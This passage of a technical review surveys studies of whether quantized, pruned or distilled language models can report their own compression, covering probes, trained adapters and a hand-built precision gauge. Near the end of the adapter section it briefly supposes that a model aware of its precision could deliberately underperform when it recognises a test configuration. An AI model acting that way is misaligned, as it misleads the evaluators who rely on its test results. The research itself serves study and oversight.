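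In 41 percent of the unfinished attempts at 60 percent sparsity, the correct answer had already appeared, typically about 13 percent of the way through the text. Raising the length limit fourfold hardly improved accuracy. To find out why the pruned models did not stop, the researchers gave them the unpruned model's correct reasoning, cut off where that model had ended it. At 60 percent sparsity, the 7B model gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability of 0.92, so it would usually have stopped there too. When it wrote its own reasoning, it tended to get caught in loops first. On AIME problems, a paragraph that repeated earlier material was followed by another repetition 3 percent of the time in the unpruned model's text and 33 percent of the time at 60 percent sparsity. At 70 percent sparsity, the stopping signal itself failed, with the marker's probability dropping to 0.04.

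Anyone reading the output could easily spot such repetition, so a looping model's report of a fault would be poor evidence that the report is grounded in its internals. Researchers who compare only final answers would miss this difference in behavior, especially on easy problems.

The scoring method can also hide damage. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the results on MMLU. Only removing the earliest layers did much harm when they scored the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle and late layers also caused large drops when the models had to write out an answer. A pruned model can therefore seem to match the original on multiple-choice questions scored by probability, yet differ when asked to describe itself in its own words.

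### Why a distilled student is the loosest match

Distillation trains a student only to match its teacher's outputs. Any internal mechanism that produces similar probabilities does equally well, so similar answers are weak evidence that the two models compute them in the same way. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) makes transferring the teacher's mechanisms a separate training goal, which would be unnecessary if matching outputs ensured that transfer.

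*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the mechanisms of GPT-2, a twelve-layer teacher, with those of its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. It used the Mary-and-John task and another in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favor numbers above 32.

GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8 percent of the sentences and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. The heads that copy the name in GPT-2 are in its upper layers, and no head in DistilGPT-2 performed this function. DistilGPT-2 may have favored whichever name appeared more often, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this.

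On the task with years, the student, DistilGPT-2, did almost as well as its teacher, GPT-2, with 87.3 percent accuracy against 94.0. GPT-2 uses an attention head in its tenth layer to help compare the years. The student had a head with a very similar attention pattern (the average correlation was 0.945) in its fifth layer, which is at the same relative depth. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the mechanism into the shallower network. A simpler explanation may be that the student's head began as a copy of the teacher's, since DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer and the two heads have the same number within their layers. A student that starts from random weights would have no copied layers, so its mechanisms could differ more from the teacher's.

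### Ranking the copies by how closely they match

The table ranks the four kinds of copy by how nearly they meet the condition of same behavior, from closest to loosest.

| Copy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | With GPTQ, 0.3 to 1.4 percent of MMLU answers flipped in the five chat models of Dutta and colleagues |
| 4-bit | In the same models, 4 to 11 percent flipped, depending on model and method |
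| Pruned | Reasoning on GSM8K doubled in length at 20 percent sparsity (Jing and colleagues), and failures to stop rose steeply between 50 and 60 percent (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Distilled | One task largely survived and another collapsed in DistilGPT-2 (Faumi and Sumanathilaka) |

Pruning also lowers benchmark scores more than quantization does. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with two of every four weights removed. It solved 51.9 percent of the GSM8K problems, against 83.5 percent for the original.

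Neighboring ranks overlap. In Felicio's measurements, the median Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original was 0.0009 at 8 bits and 0.108 at 4 bits, while most pruned copies lay above 0.1, so a lightly pruned copy can be as close to the original as a 4-bit one. Depending on the method, an 8-bit copy can also change more than a 4-bit one. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit scheme that also rounds the activations, flipped 13.6 percent of Llama 2 7B Chat's MMLU answers, more than any 4-bit scheme that Dutta and colleagues tried on that model.

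The ranking of distilled models is the least certain, because it is based on a single pair of small models and on the argument about training. They rank last because a student is a different network from its teacher and may not reach the same answers in the same way. A good student may well answer more questions correctly than a heavily pruned copy.

A 4-bit copy is a more informative test than an 8-bit copy because its internals have changed more, yet it still gives most of the original model's answers. The 8-bit copy behaves most like the original, but its internals have also changed least.

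## Whether a model can tell that it has been quantized

In two 2025 studies, researchers asked language models about their own precision and got conflicting results. Poon and Xu (2025), in *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization*, questioned several models, including Qwen, Mistral, Llama and GPT-3.5. They reported that many identified their compression status accurately, especially when the prompt included reference examples. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined whether customers could detect a provider secretly switching to a cheaper copy of a model. The models could name their family and maker, but they answered direct questions about quantization or parameter count correctly less than 5 percent of the time. Many of the other responses were refusals or invented values.

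Izawa and colleagues later objected that Poon and Xu's examples leaked the labels and that the study had no chance baseline. Suppose the prompt for a 4-bit copy contains three sample exchanges that all end in "quantized". The copy can answer correctly by continuing the pattern, and the 16-bit original would give the same answer to that prompt. Without a baseline, a high score could also come from a model that always answers "quantized". A leak would also produce the improvement Poon and Xu saw when they added examples, so their result is weak evidence that models can detect quantization.

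### Asking without examples

Izawa and colleagues removed the examples and compared every quantized copy with its original. They quantized the weights of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B to 8 and 4 bits, using round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ. For GPTQ, they tried group sizes of 64 and 256 as well as the usual 128.

They asked three questions: whether anyone had modified the model internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question had 240 versions. The versions of the two yes-or-no questions combined ten ways of stating that the odds were even, four instructions, three answer formats and both orders of the options. The versions of the bit-width question combined ten framings, four instructions and all six orders of the three options. Each copy answered every version three times, giving 720 answers per copy for each question.

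With its reasoning mode off, the model had to give the letter of an option before explaining its choice. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the question and the answer instructions, so the model had no earlier text of its own to infer its state from. In the second, the prompt began with an ordinary benchmark question and the model's own answer to it, so any visible damage in that answer could have influenced the report.

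Even the 16-bit originals' self-reports of their state were unreliable, so the useful measure is how much a quantized copy's answers differ from its original's. Izawa and colleagues found no meaningful difference at 8 bits. At 4 bits, self-reports of being quantized became more frequent in Qwen3-8B but hardly changed in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B. The 4-bit results also varied widely between rounding methods, with error margins of nearly 20 percent. Adding the copy's own text brought no consistent improvement.

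The shift in Qwen3-8B therefore does not show that it detected its low precision. A model that could detect this should move toward "quantized" under every 4-bit method. Izawa and colleagues suggest that severe loss of performance caused the shifts, but their benchmark scores don't fit this explanation well. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4-bit copies of Qwen3-8B lost only 1.3 points on average. The 4-bit copies of Qwen3-32B lost 15.7 points on average, and 43.3 with round-to-nearest, yet that model's self-reports stayed about the same. A more likely explanation is that rounding flipped answers the model had chosen by a small margin, as it does on benchmark questions.

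### Traces in the text

A model might fail to report its precision because it contains no information about that precision, or because the information never reaches its answer. Izawa and colleagues distinguish these cases by looking for a *fingerprint*, a trace that identifies which version is running. The *readout* is the path by which such a trace could reach the model's words.

The researchers first looked for traces of quantization in the models' answers. The 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model answered 3,000 questions from three datasets. The researchers fed the answers to the 16-bit original, averaged its activations over each answer, and trained a linear probe to identify which version had written it. Accuracy stayed just below 40 percent, against 33.3 percent by chance. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe correctly identified 47.6 percent of the 4-bit answers, 36.7 percent of the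 16-bit answers and 29.8 percent of the 8-bit answers, an average of 38.0 percent. With 1,350 test answers, guessing would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the answers probably do contain a trace of quantization, but a very weak one.

Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of text classifier to distinguish the output of models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from the output of their 8-bit copies. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 percent, where guessing gives 50.

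Other kinds of text reveal more about whether a model has been quantized. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked Qwen3 models for random strings of sixteen binary digits. They set their detector to wrongly flag about 5 percent of replies from the 16-bit version. Judging one reply at a time, it flagged 35 percent of the 4-bit replies at 0.6 billion parameters, 74 percent at 1.7 billion and all of them at 4 billion. Random digits may be revealing because neither 0 nor 1 is correct, so the margin between them is small and rounding can easily change which one the model picks.

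Having a reference copy of the model helps a verifier detect quantization. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check in which the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so an honest provider has little choice over which tokens it returns. The check detects 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens of output.

Izawa and colleagues conclude that text lacks signals that would distinguish a quantized model from the original. That seems right for ordinary answers from their models, judged one at a time, but it may not hold for larger models. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simple detector of character patterns on stored text completions. It separated 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama 3 70B from the 16-bit version almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter model. Cai and colleagues' classifiers had failed on 8-bit copies of a 70-billion-parameter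 Llama, and it is unclear why the two studies' results differ.

### Traces in the activations

A probe can detect quantization from a model's activations. Izawa and colleagues gave identical prompts to the 16-bit original and its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies, then trained a probe to tell the three apart from their activations at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was 33.3 percent, or chance, at the embedding layer, which they had not quantized, and nearly 100 percent after the first quantized layer. It stayed there through the middle of the network, then fell in the last third but remained above 80 percent. Averaging the activations over the whole prompt gave an accuracy of about 70 to 90 percent.

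The model's version could be identified from MLP outputs almost perfectly in the early layers and about 80 percent of the time in the final ones. Attention outputs became more revealing with depth, and accuracy approached 100 percent in the final layers. Izawa and colleagues suggest that early MLP layers directly reflect their own rounding errors, while attention gathers errors from many tokens as it passes information forward.

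The model computes the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about quantization is available there when it starts to answer, but its reports don't reflect it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, found the same gap in Qwen3-1.7B, which did no better than chance at choosing its number format from nine options, although probes could identify the coarser formats.

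A probe's success is still weak evidence that the activations represent bit width itself. The probe only had to distinguish three particular networks, which differ in every rounded weight. It might distinguish the original just as well from a 16-bit copy with a little random noise added to its weights, but the researchers did not test this.

### Why direction matters more than magnitude

Izawa and colleagues tested the length and direction of activation vectors separately. A probe given only the length reached about 60 percent in the middle layers and fell to chance in the deep ones. When they scaled all vectors to the same length, so that only direction could differ, a probe given the scaled vectors did as well as one given the originals.

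The arithmetic of rounding suggests why. Let W be a layer's original weights, W̃ the rounded ones and x the incoming activations. The rounded layer computes

W̃x = Wx + Ex, where E = W̃ − W.

The error matrix E is the same for every prompt, so the output shifts on average by Ex̄, where x̄ is the average input over many prompts. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) derives this shift and subtracts it to restore accuracy.

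In the earlier example with four weights, a third activation of 10 made the output about 0.21 too high. If that activation is 10 on average, the output will be too high by the same amount on average. A real layer has thousands of outputs, each with its own average error, some positive and some negative. These average errors form a vector that points in the same direction across prompts, and a linear probe can learn to detect it.

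The same shift may barely affect the length of the activation vector. If the shift is a tenth as long as the original vector and at right angles to it, the length grows by a factor of √1.01, an increase of about 0.5 percent. Ordinary differences between prompts could easily hide a change that small.

This account also implies that every rounding method, and every group size, leaves a different fingerprint, because each produces its own E.

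### Training a model to judge text

Izawa and colleagues then tried to teach models to recognize quantization, starting with text. They fine-tuned each 16-bit original with a LoRA adapter on 42,000 examples of three kinds. In the first, the model saw one text and had to name the bit width of the version that wrote it. In the second, it saw two answers to the same question and had to pick the one written at a given bit width. In the third, it chose among answers from all three versions. The table shows percent accuracy after training.

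| Model | One text | Two texts | Three texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3 | 58.3 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.2 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.0 | 60.1 | 62.7 |

With three texts, the models picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85 percent of the time but confused the 16-bit and 8-bit answers. A model that finds the 4-bit answer 85 percent of the time and guesses between the other two would have an overall accuracy of (85 + 50 + 50)/3, or about 62 percent. This is almost exactly the accuracy in the table, so nearly all the improvement with three texts came from recognizing 4-bit output.

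Comparing a quantized model's answer with the 16-bit answer to the same question probably helps because it holds the question constant. A clumsy sentence in a single answer could come from rounding or from a difficult question, but only rounding would explain why the quantized answer is clumsier than the 16-bit one.

The researchers' filtering affects these numbers in both directions. They dropped questions on which all three versions wrote identical text, where a judge could only guess. But they also dropped refusals and repetitive or degenerate answers, which might have been the clearest signs of damage.

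In this experiment, an unaltered model judged text from other versions, so the experiment tested what can be inferred from the text, not self-report. The trained judge can serve as the text-only observer described earlier. Its accuracy after one ordinary answer was only 35 to 39 percent, which a copy's own report would need to beat.

### Training one adapter on three precisions

To connect the internal fingerprint to the model's words, Izawa and colleagues adapted a method from *Introspection Adapters* (2026). That work fine-tuned many versions of a model, each with a different behavior, and trained a single adapter that made each version describe its own. Izawa and colleagues attached one adapter to the 16-bit original and to its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies, asked all three the same question about bit width, and trained the adapter to produce the right answer for each. The adapter minimizes

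L(θ) = −(1/3K) Σₘ Σₚ (1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | xₘ, y₁…yₜ₋₁; Wₚ, θ).

Here m runs over the K training prompts, p over the precisions 16, 8 and 4, and t over the T tokens of the correct answer for that precision. The prompt is xₘ, yₜ is token t of that answer, Wₚ are the frozen weights at precision p, and θ are the adapter's weights. π is the probability the model gives yₜ. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct answer, with equal weight on the three precisions.

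Only Wₚ and the correct answer differ between the three cases. Each prompt began with an ordinary question and an answer written by the 16-bit model, so the model could not tell from the text which version was running. If the activations carried no information about this either, the model could do no better than give each bit width a probability of one third. For a one-token answer, the loss could then not fall below ln 3, or about 1.10.

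All four models learned to report their precision, passing 90 percent accuracy within 600 steps and later reaching 100 percent on 20 question wordings kept out of training. As a control, the researchers repeated the training for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with three identical 16-bit networks labeled 16, 8 and 4 bits. Accuracy never rose above 33 percent, so the successful reports depended on real differences between the networks.

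Under the definition used here, these reports track the change from 16 to 8 to 4 bits. Izawa and colleagues also asked the trained models the original questions about modification and quantization, this time after an answer the model had written itself. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies said "modified" and "quantized" much more often than before training, but so did the 16-bit originals. The training had taught the models to name a bit width without teaching them that 16 bits meant "not quantized".

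### Failure on unfamiliar rounding methods

The adapter was trained on GPTQ copies with a group size of 128. When Izawa and colleagues attached it to 8-bit copies made with AWQ or round-to-nearest, the models always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also dropped sharply on GPTQ copies with group sizes of 64 and 256, despite the same bit width and algorithm. A second adapter, trained on both GPTQ and AWQ, had perfect accuracy on those two but failed on the rest.

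The separate error matrices suggest a simple explanation. The adapter could learn one direction for the 8-bit GPTQ copy, another for the 4-bit copy, and "16-bit" as the answer when neither is present. An 8-bit AWQ copy has small errors in a third direction, so it would get the default answer. Such an adapter would work much like the linear probe, except that it would raise the probability of a word. It would not need to represent the model's own condition, and Ferrara would class it as first-order leakage.

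Izawa and colleagues infer that no universal trace of quantization exists. Their experiment does not establish this, because training reinforces whichever feature most easily separates the three copies, even if another would have transferred. A stricter test would train on many rounding methods and test on several others. It would also include the damage-matched control, a 16-bit copy with noisy weights, for which the correct answer is still "16-bit".

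They propose two remedies. One is to let the model reason in text before it answers. The other is to have it memorize what its activations look like at full precision and report any departure from that. The second resembles the mechanism that might let a network detect a permanent change, and it would not need a separate label for every method.

Training on bit-width labels also made the models' answers to general questions too short and slightly lowered their benchmark scores. Izawa and colleagues note that a model aware of its precision could help expose tampering, or could deliberately underperform when it recognized a test configuration. Neither is practical yet because the readout fails when the group size changes. The researchers studied only quantization, not pruning or distillation, in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and list removing layers as future work.

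### The comparison with anosognosia

*Anosognosia in LLMs* is named after a condition that can follow a stroke, in which a patient with one side of the body paralyzed may insist that both arms work. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, this happens in 10 to 18 percent of patients with one-sided weakness in the acute phase after a stroke.

The comparison works best when a model carries a fingerprint of quantization but does not report it. Some patients seem to have information about their paralysis that they do not express. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes patients who deny being paralyzed but avoid tasks that need the paralyzed limb. In a 2007 experiment by Nardone and colleagues, summarized in *Implicit Selective Attention*, patients who denied their paralysis responded more slowly than healthy people when distracting words referred to paralysis,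 but not when the words were neutral. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) treats the condition as a failure of connections in the brain, which resembles a missing readout. But the patients' unexpressed information affects their behavior in a way that fits the paralysis, while the probes show only that a separate classifier can use the model's fingerprint.

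Izawa and colleagues also contrast their models, which gained nothing from their own text, with patients who regain awareness by watching themselves on video. The clinical evidence for such recoveries is limited. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* cites a few case studies, including two patients who recognized their paralysis after seeing a video, 15 and 89 days after their strokes. The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* found video feedback helpful, though treatments as a whole had very uneven results and some benefits did not last.

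Another, simpler reason the models' text did not help is that an ordinary answer from a 4-bit copy usually shows nothing wrong, whereas anyone watching a video can see an arm fail to move. A closer match to the video would be output from an obviously damaged model, such as the looping text that heavy pruning produces.

A model with access to its own weights might come closer still to telling that it has been quantized. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model found a fault in a copy of itself by comparing the largest weight in each matrix with the median weight. The same approach should expose quantization, because a group of 4-bit weights sharing one scale can contain at most sixteen different values. But the model would be inspecting itself from outside, as any capable model could inspect any other.

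Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, describe impairments of awareness that are specific to one domain. Izawa and colleagues report a similar split in the trained models, which name their bit width correctly but misjudge whether they are modified. The similarity may be superficial, since the training rewarded correct answers to only one of these questions.

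The comparison is weakest on the origin of the failure. On one account of anosognosia, a healthy brain compares intended movements with actual ones, and the patient loses this ability after a stroke. The 16-bit originals could not report their precision either, and Izawa and colleagues accept that language models probably never developed the circuits for it. High blood pressure is perhaps a better comparison. People usually don't notice it, though a cuff detects it easily, and doctors don't call this anosognosia because people never had a sense for blood pressure.

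## A model built to report its own numerical precision

Dai and Fan built a gauge for numerical precision into two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models then named their own number format correctly in about 99 percent of trials, so a language model can report its own compression accurately. To build the gauge, they had to design one token and one attention head by hand and add tens of millions of trained weights. It works only under fairly narrow conditions.

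### Nine formats, three with nearly the same weights

Dai and Fan ran both models in nine number formats using llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. Three are floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation. Of these, fp32 uses 32 bits per number, while fp16 and bf16 use 16. The other six, q8_0, q6_K, q5_K, q4_K, q3_K and q2_K, round weights to a grid, and the digit after the "q" is the approximate number of bits per weight. In Qwen3-1.7B, the median rounding error ranges from 0.55 percent of a weight's value at q8_0 to 30 percent at q2_K.

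The floating-point copies are the hardest to tell apart. The developers of both models released them in bf16, and fp32 can store every bf16 number exactly, so the fp32 and bf16 copies have identical weights. The fp16 copy differs only in a few tiny values. The copies also differ in their arithmetic, because on the processor Dai and Fan used, llama.cpp converts the activations to fp16 before multiplying them by fp16 weights, and to bf16 before multiplying them by bf16 weights.

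When the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B had to choose among the nine formats, it was right in 11.5 percent of 1,224 trials, where guessing gives 11.1 percent. It picked fp32 or fp16 regardless of its true format. When it answered in its own words, it denied having a precision at all, and at q2_K it produced only garbage. A linear probe given only the three floating-point copies told them apart 60 percent of the time at the first layer, where chance is 33 percent, but did no better than chance by the middle of the network.

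### From rounding to words

The gauge consists of a special token, an attention head and a set of neurons, which Dai and Fan call the organ, the nerve and the cortex. They widened the network to make room for the new parts without changing the original weights. With the new weights set to zero, the widened model computed exactly the same activations as the original in all nine formats.

Dai and Fan took a token that Qwen3 never uses and replaced the 2,048 numbers in its stored vector with values that each numerical format rounds differently. The chat software inserts this token near the start of every conversation, always after the same few tokens. Its activations in the first layers therefore depend only on the format.

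A toy example shows how rounding can identify a format. Suppose the largest value in a stored group is 1 and the grid runs from 0 to 1. An idealized q4_K divides this range into 15 equal steps, and an idealized q3_K divides it into 4.

| Intended value | After q4_K | Error | After q3_K | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5/15 = 0.333 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 1/4 | 4/15 = 0.267 | 0.017 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0 |

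The value 1/3 is unchanged in q4_K, because a third of 15 is a whole number, but it changes in q3_K. The value 1/4 changes in q4_K but not in q3_K. Anyone who knows the intended values can therefore tell the two formats apart by checking which value changed.

The real software doesn't always use the expected grid because it searches for the one that best fits each group of numbers. For example, q5_K should have 31 steps, but the software switches to 30 and so keeps 1/3 exactly. Dai and Fan therefore measured every candidate value with the software itself. The measured error for 1/3 in q3_K was 0.083, as in the table, and for 1/4 in q4_K it was 0.014. They also added numbers slightly above a round value to distinguish the floating-point formats. Only fp32 can store some of these exactly, while fp32 and fp16 can both store others that bf16 rounds.

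The added attention head, in layer 3, carries this information to the rest of the conversation. An attention head scores the current token and every earlier one, and weights them by the exponentials of their scores. In Qwen3, Dai and Fan set the head's weights by hand so that the special token scores about +55 and every other token about −55. This gives the special token more than 10⁴⁷ times the weight of any other, so the rest of the conversation has practically no influence on the head's output. The head converts the special token's activations into one of nine codes, each made of eight numbers. It adds this code to the residual stream at every later position, in directions where ordinary text produces very little activation. In Qwen3, the two most similar codes are 1.28 units apart, and the codes measured in llama.cpp differ from the designed ones by at most 0.023.

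The codes depend on how the program does arithmetic as well as on how the stored values are rounded. On the ARM processor that Dai and Fan used, llama.cpp adds fp16 products in fp16, which accounts for most of the 1.49-unit difference between Qwen3's fp32 and fp16 codes. On an x86 processor, where llama.cpp adds the same products in fp32, the difference is only about 0.4 units.

Finally, 256 added neurons in each layer from 4 to 27 turn the code into words. Dai and Fan trained only these neurons, which contain 38 million weights in Qwen3. The training rewarded the answer "Precision:" followed by the right format, and penalized any departure from the unmodified model's probabilities on ordinary conversations in the same format.

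### Contrast training and code swapping

Training used a simulator that imitated llama.cpp's arithmetic closely but not exactly. The table shows how often different versions of Qwen3 named the right format on the questions used during development.

| Version | In the simulator | In llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| No special token or added head | 62.5% | 60.6% |
| Token and head, one format per training step | 34.7% | not tested |
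| Several formats per step (contrast) | 100% | 66.7% |
| Contrast and code swapping | 100% | 100% |

Without the token and head, the added neurons had only the traces that quantization happens to leave in the activations. They classified the four coarsest formats correctly every time and q6_K about half the time. Their outputs for fp32, fp16, bf16 and q8_0 were nearly identical, so they could get only about one of those four right. The total is 5.5 formats out of nine, or 61 percent, which explains the plateau.

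This was a single run with one training recipe, and other recipes might do better. Izawa and colleagues' shared adapter failed on unfamiliar rounding methods but did learn to distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit copies of larger models. The three floating-point formats would probably remain hard to tell apart, because the probe separated them poorly.

Contrast training means asking the same questions under several formats within one training step. If a step contains only q4_K, the model can improve by making "q4_K" a more likely answer to everything. With three formats in the step, no single answer is right for all of them, so the model has to use something that differs between the formats. In the simulator, 150 steps of contrast training raised accuracy from 35 to 100 percent.

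But the neurons trained this way misnamed three of the nine formats in llama.cpp. They had learned to rely on accidental traces of rounding from the rest of the network, and these differed between the simulator and the real program by up to half their size. Dai and Fan then introduced code swapping. In half of the examples, the network ran in one format but received the code of another, and the correct answer was the code's format. A model can solve such examples only by using the code and ignoring the traces. In nine simulated conflicts between code and network, the report never followed the code before this training and followed it in eight afterwards. The final version also trained for longer, but the conflict test makes code swapping the most likely reason for its success in llama.cpp.

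### Accuracy and side effects

Dai and Fan tested the finished models with 72 questions not used in training, in six languages and five kinds of conversation. Qwen3 chose the right format in 3,125 of 3,128 trials (99.9 percent) and Llama in 3,095 (98.9 percent). Qwen3 told the three floating-point formats apart in 967 of 968 trials.

Llama made 33 errors. In 15 of them, its fp32 copy reported fp16, nearly always after questions that listed categories such as "full, half, or quantized". In the other 18, its q4_K copy named another integer format, mostly after a long document. The wording of the question evidently had some effect on the answer even when the code was clear.

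In free-form answers, Qwen3 named the correct format 86 percent of the time and Llama 99 percent. Qwen3 named a wrong format only once in 1,296 answers. Its other misses named no format, for instance because it did not treat "Name your numeric format" as a question about precision, or because it stayed in character as a pirate.

The additions did not measurably change mathematical ability. On MATH-500, in the five formats tested, every difference from the unmodified model was within three percentage points, and none was statistically significant. The average rose from 57.8 to 58.3 percent for Qwen3 and from 43.6 to 44.2 percent for Llama. Other behavior shifted a little, as the first token of the answer changed on about a fifth of ordinary prompts, for example from "Sure" to "Certainly".

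### Causal tests

To check that the reports depend on the code, Dai and Fan interfered with it in three ways.

First, they silenced the head by subtracting its code from the residual stream, leaving every token in place. They had lost the original trained neurons, so they used a retrained set, which was right in all 216 trials when intact. With the head silenced, Qwen3 was right in 71 trials and Llama in 58, compared with 24 expected from guessing. Most of the remaining successes came from the coarsest formats, which leave strong traces of their own. The models still answered "Precision:" and a format, but usually the wrong one. Producing a report is therefore separate from identifying the correct format in these models.

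Second, they replaced the code with that of another format. Qwen3 then named the injected format in 68 percent of trials, and Llama in 79 percent. Without q2_K, the figures were 86 to 87 percent. The q2_K copies did not follow any injected code, probably because their own traces are so strong.

Third, they stored the special token in one format and the rest of the network in another. In seven such conflicts, neither model mainly named the token's format. Each most often named the network's format or a third one that neither part used. For instance, when Qwen3 ran at q8_0 with a q4_K token, it answered bf16 every time. A second training run of Qwen3 with the same recipe produced the same most common answer as the first in only two of the seven conflicts.

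A difference in the codes explains the apparent contradiction with the second test, where the models received a code they knew from training. In the third test, the early layers processed a token rounded in one format with the arithmetic of another, which produced a code that matched none of the nine. The neurons had not been trained to respond to such a code, so the result depended on chance details of the training run.

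### Where the gauge fails

The same problem affects many files that people download. For q5_K and below, llama.cpp's default files mix several precisions because a good mixture greatly reduces the error for a slight increase in size, according to Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation. The popular Q4_K_M file stores some early layers more precisely than the special token. One trained version of Qwen3 labeled it bf16, another mostly labeled it q4_K, and both versions of Llama labeled it q6_K. Even a pure q6_K file caused errors if it was produced on an x86 machine, because the search for the best grid gave slightly different results there. On such files, Qwen3 was right in 1 of 24 trials and Llama in none.

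Formats outside the training set also received misleading names. Llama called the 4-bit format Q4_0 "fp32" in every trial. None of the nine options was exactly right, but a model that could sense coarseness should have picked a similar one. The code identifies a particular grid without indicating how coarse it is. Dai and Fan note that the token also contains random values whose error grows steadily with coarseness, which a future version could use.

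The gauge also needs calibration for each *backend*, the part of llama.cpp that does the arithmetic on a given type of hardware. The table shows correct answers out of 216 for models trained on codes from the ARM processor.

| Backend | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| ARM processor | 216 | 212 |
| x86 processor | 165 | 164 |
| CUDA (Nvidia graphics cards) | 123 | 168 |
| Metal (Apple graphics) | 96 | 116 |

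To find out why, Dai and Fan kept the model on the ARM processor and shifted only the code, by the amount measured on CUDA or x86. This reproduced the other backend's most common answer in 71 of 72 comparisons, so nearly all the errors came from the code. After training on ARM and CUDA codes together, Qwen3 gave 216 correct answers on ARM and 209 on CUDA. It still gave only 167 on x86, whose codes were not in the training data. No calibration can separate fp32 from fp16 on Metal, which computes both in practically the same way.

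The unmodified Qwen3 solved 64.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems at fp32 and 39.4 percent at q3_K. The version with the gauge can correctly report that it is running at q3_K, but nothing in its training connects that precision with a higher risk of error. Dai and Fan leave it to later work to make a model warn its user or lower its confidence.

### Introspection or an instrument reading

Whether such a model introspects depends on how introspection is defined. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, and their answer depends on their temperature, but intuitively this is not introspection. The special token resembles the thermometer, since engineers designed it and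 the model only learned what the token's values mean.

Unlike the thermometer, which is outside the body, the token's code exists only in the network's activations. The reports therefore easily satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires accuracy and a causal link, and they do not rely on the model's own text. They also meet Lindsey's first three criteria under the conditions for which Dai and Fan calibrated the gauge. Whether they meet the fourth, metacognitive representation, is debatable. The code exists before the report, but the added neurons may only translate it into words, which Lindsey does not count as metacognitive.

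Song and colleagues say introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the process must be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider who sees only the conversation would do no better than the unmodified model, which guesses. But an outsider with access to the computer can read the format from the file. Dai and Fan reply that this label records what someone configured, which may differ from what the machine computes. Song and colleagues also suggest that some states, such as the value of a single neuron, may be too low-level for knowing them to count as introspection. Numerical precision could well be too low-level too.

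The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives a related reason to doubt that such a report is introspective. Introspection concerns mental states, so knowing that one's arms are crossed does not qualify, although knowing that they *feel* crossed does. Bit width is more like the position of an arm. The mechanism's simplicity is not a decisive objection, though, because philosophers have proposed simple mechanisms for human introspection too. David Armstrong described it as a "self-scanning process in the brain" that runs more or less continuously, and Nichols and Stich proposed a mechanism that copies a belief and adds "I believe that" in front.

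*Missing the Subject* rejects such permissive accounts for language models, partly because many systems that clearly do not introspect also monitor and regulate themselves. It also argues that a person who introspects cannot mistake someone else's state for their own. Dai and Fan's second causal test arguably produces this mistake, since the model receives a code recorded from a copy in another format and reports it as its own.

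Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, offers a third category. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. It has dedicated receptors in the muscles, and other people can check its reports, whereas introspection has no organ and no such outside check. Geiping counts a trained ability as the digital equivalent if it meets three conditions:

- The reported state exists independently of the report, and an observer with full access can verify it.
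- The state is not directly visible in the model's text.
- Natural changes in the state change the report even when the text stays the same.

Geiping trained models to report facts such as which of a layer's experts (specialized subnetworks) ranked highest for a given word. Dai and Fan's models seem to meet the same conditions for the formats and backends they were calibrated on, and "proprioception" describes them better than "introspection" does.

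Still, this gauge covers only a small part of the network. A Q4_K_M file also stores parts of eleven later layers at q6_K. When Dai and Fan kept the first three layers at q4_K and left those later layers as they were, both trained versions of Qwen3 answered "q4_K" every time. The gauge measures the precision of the layers that compute its code, so changes elsewhere can go unreported.

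## Confidence after quantization and pruning

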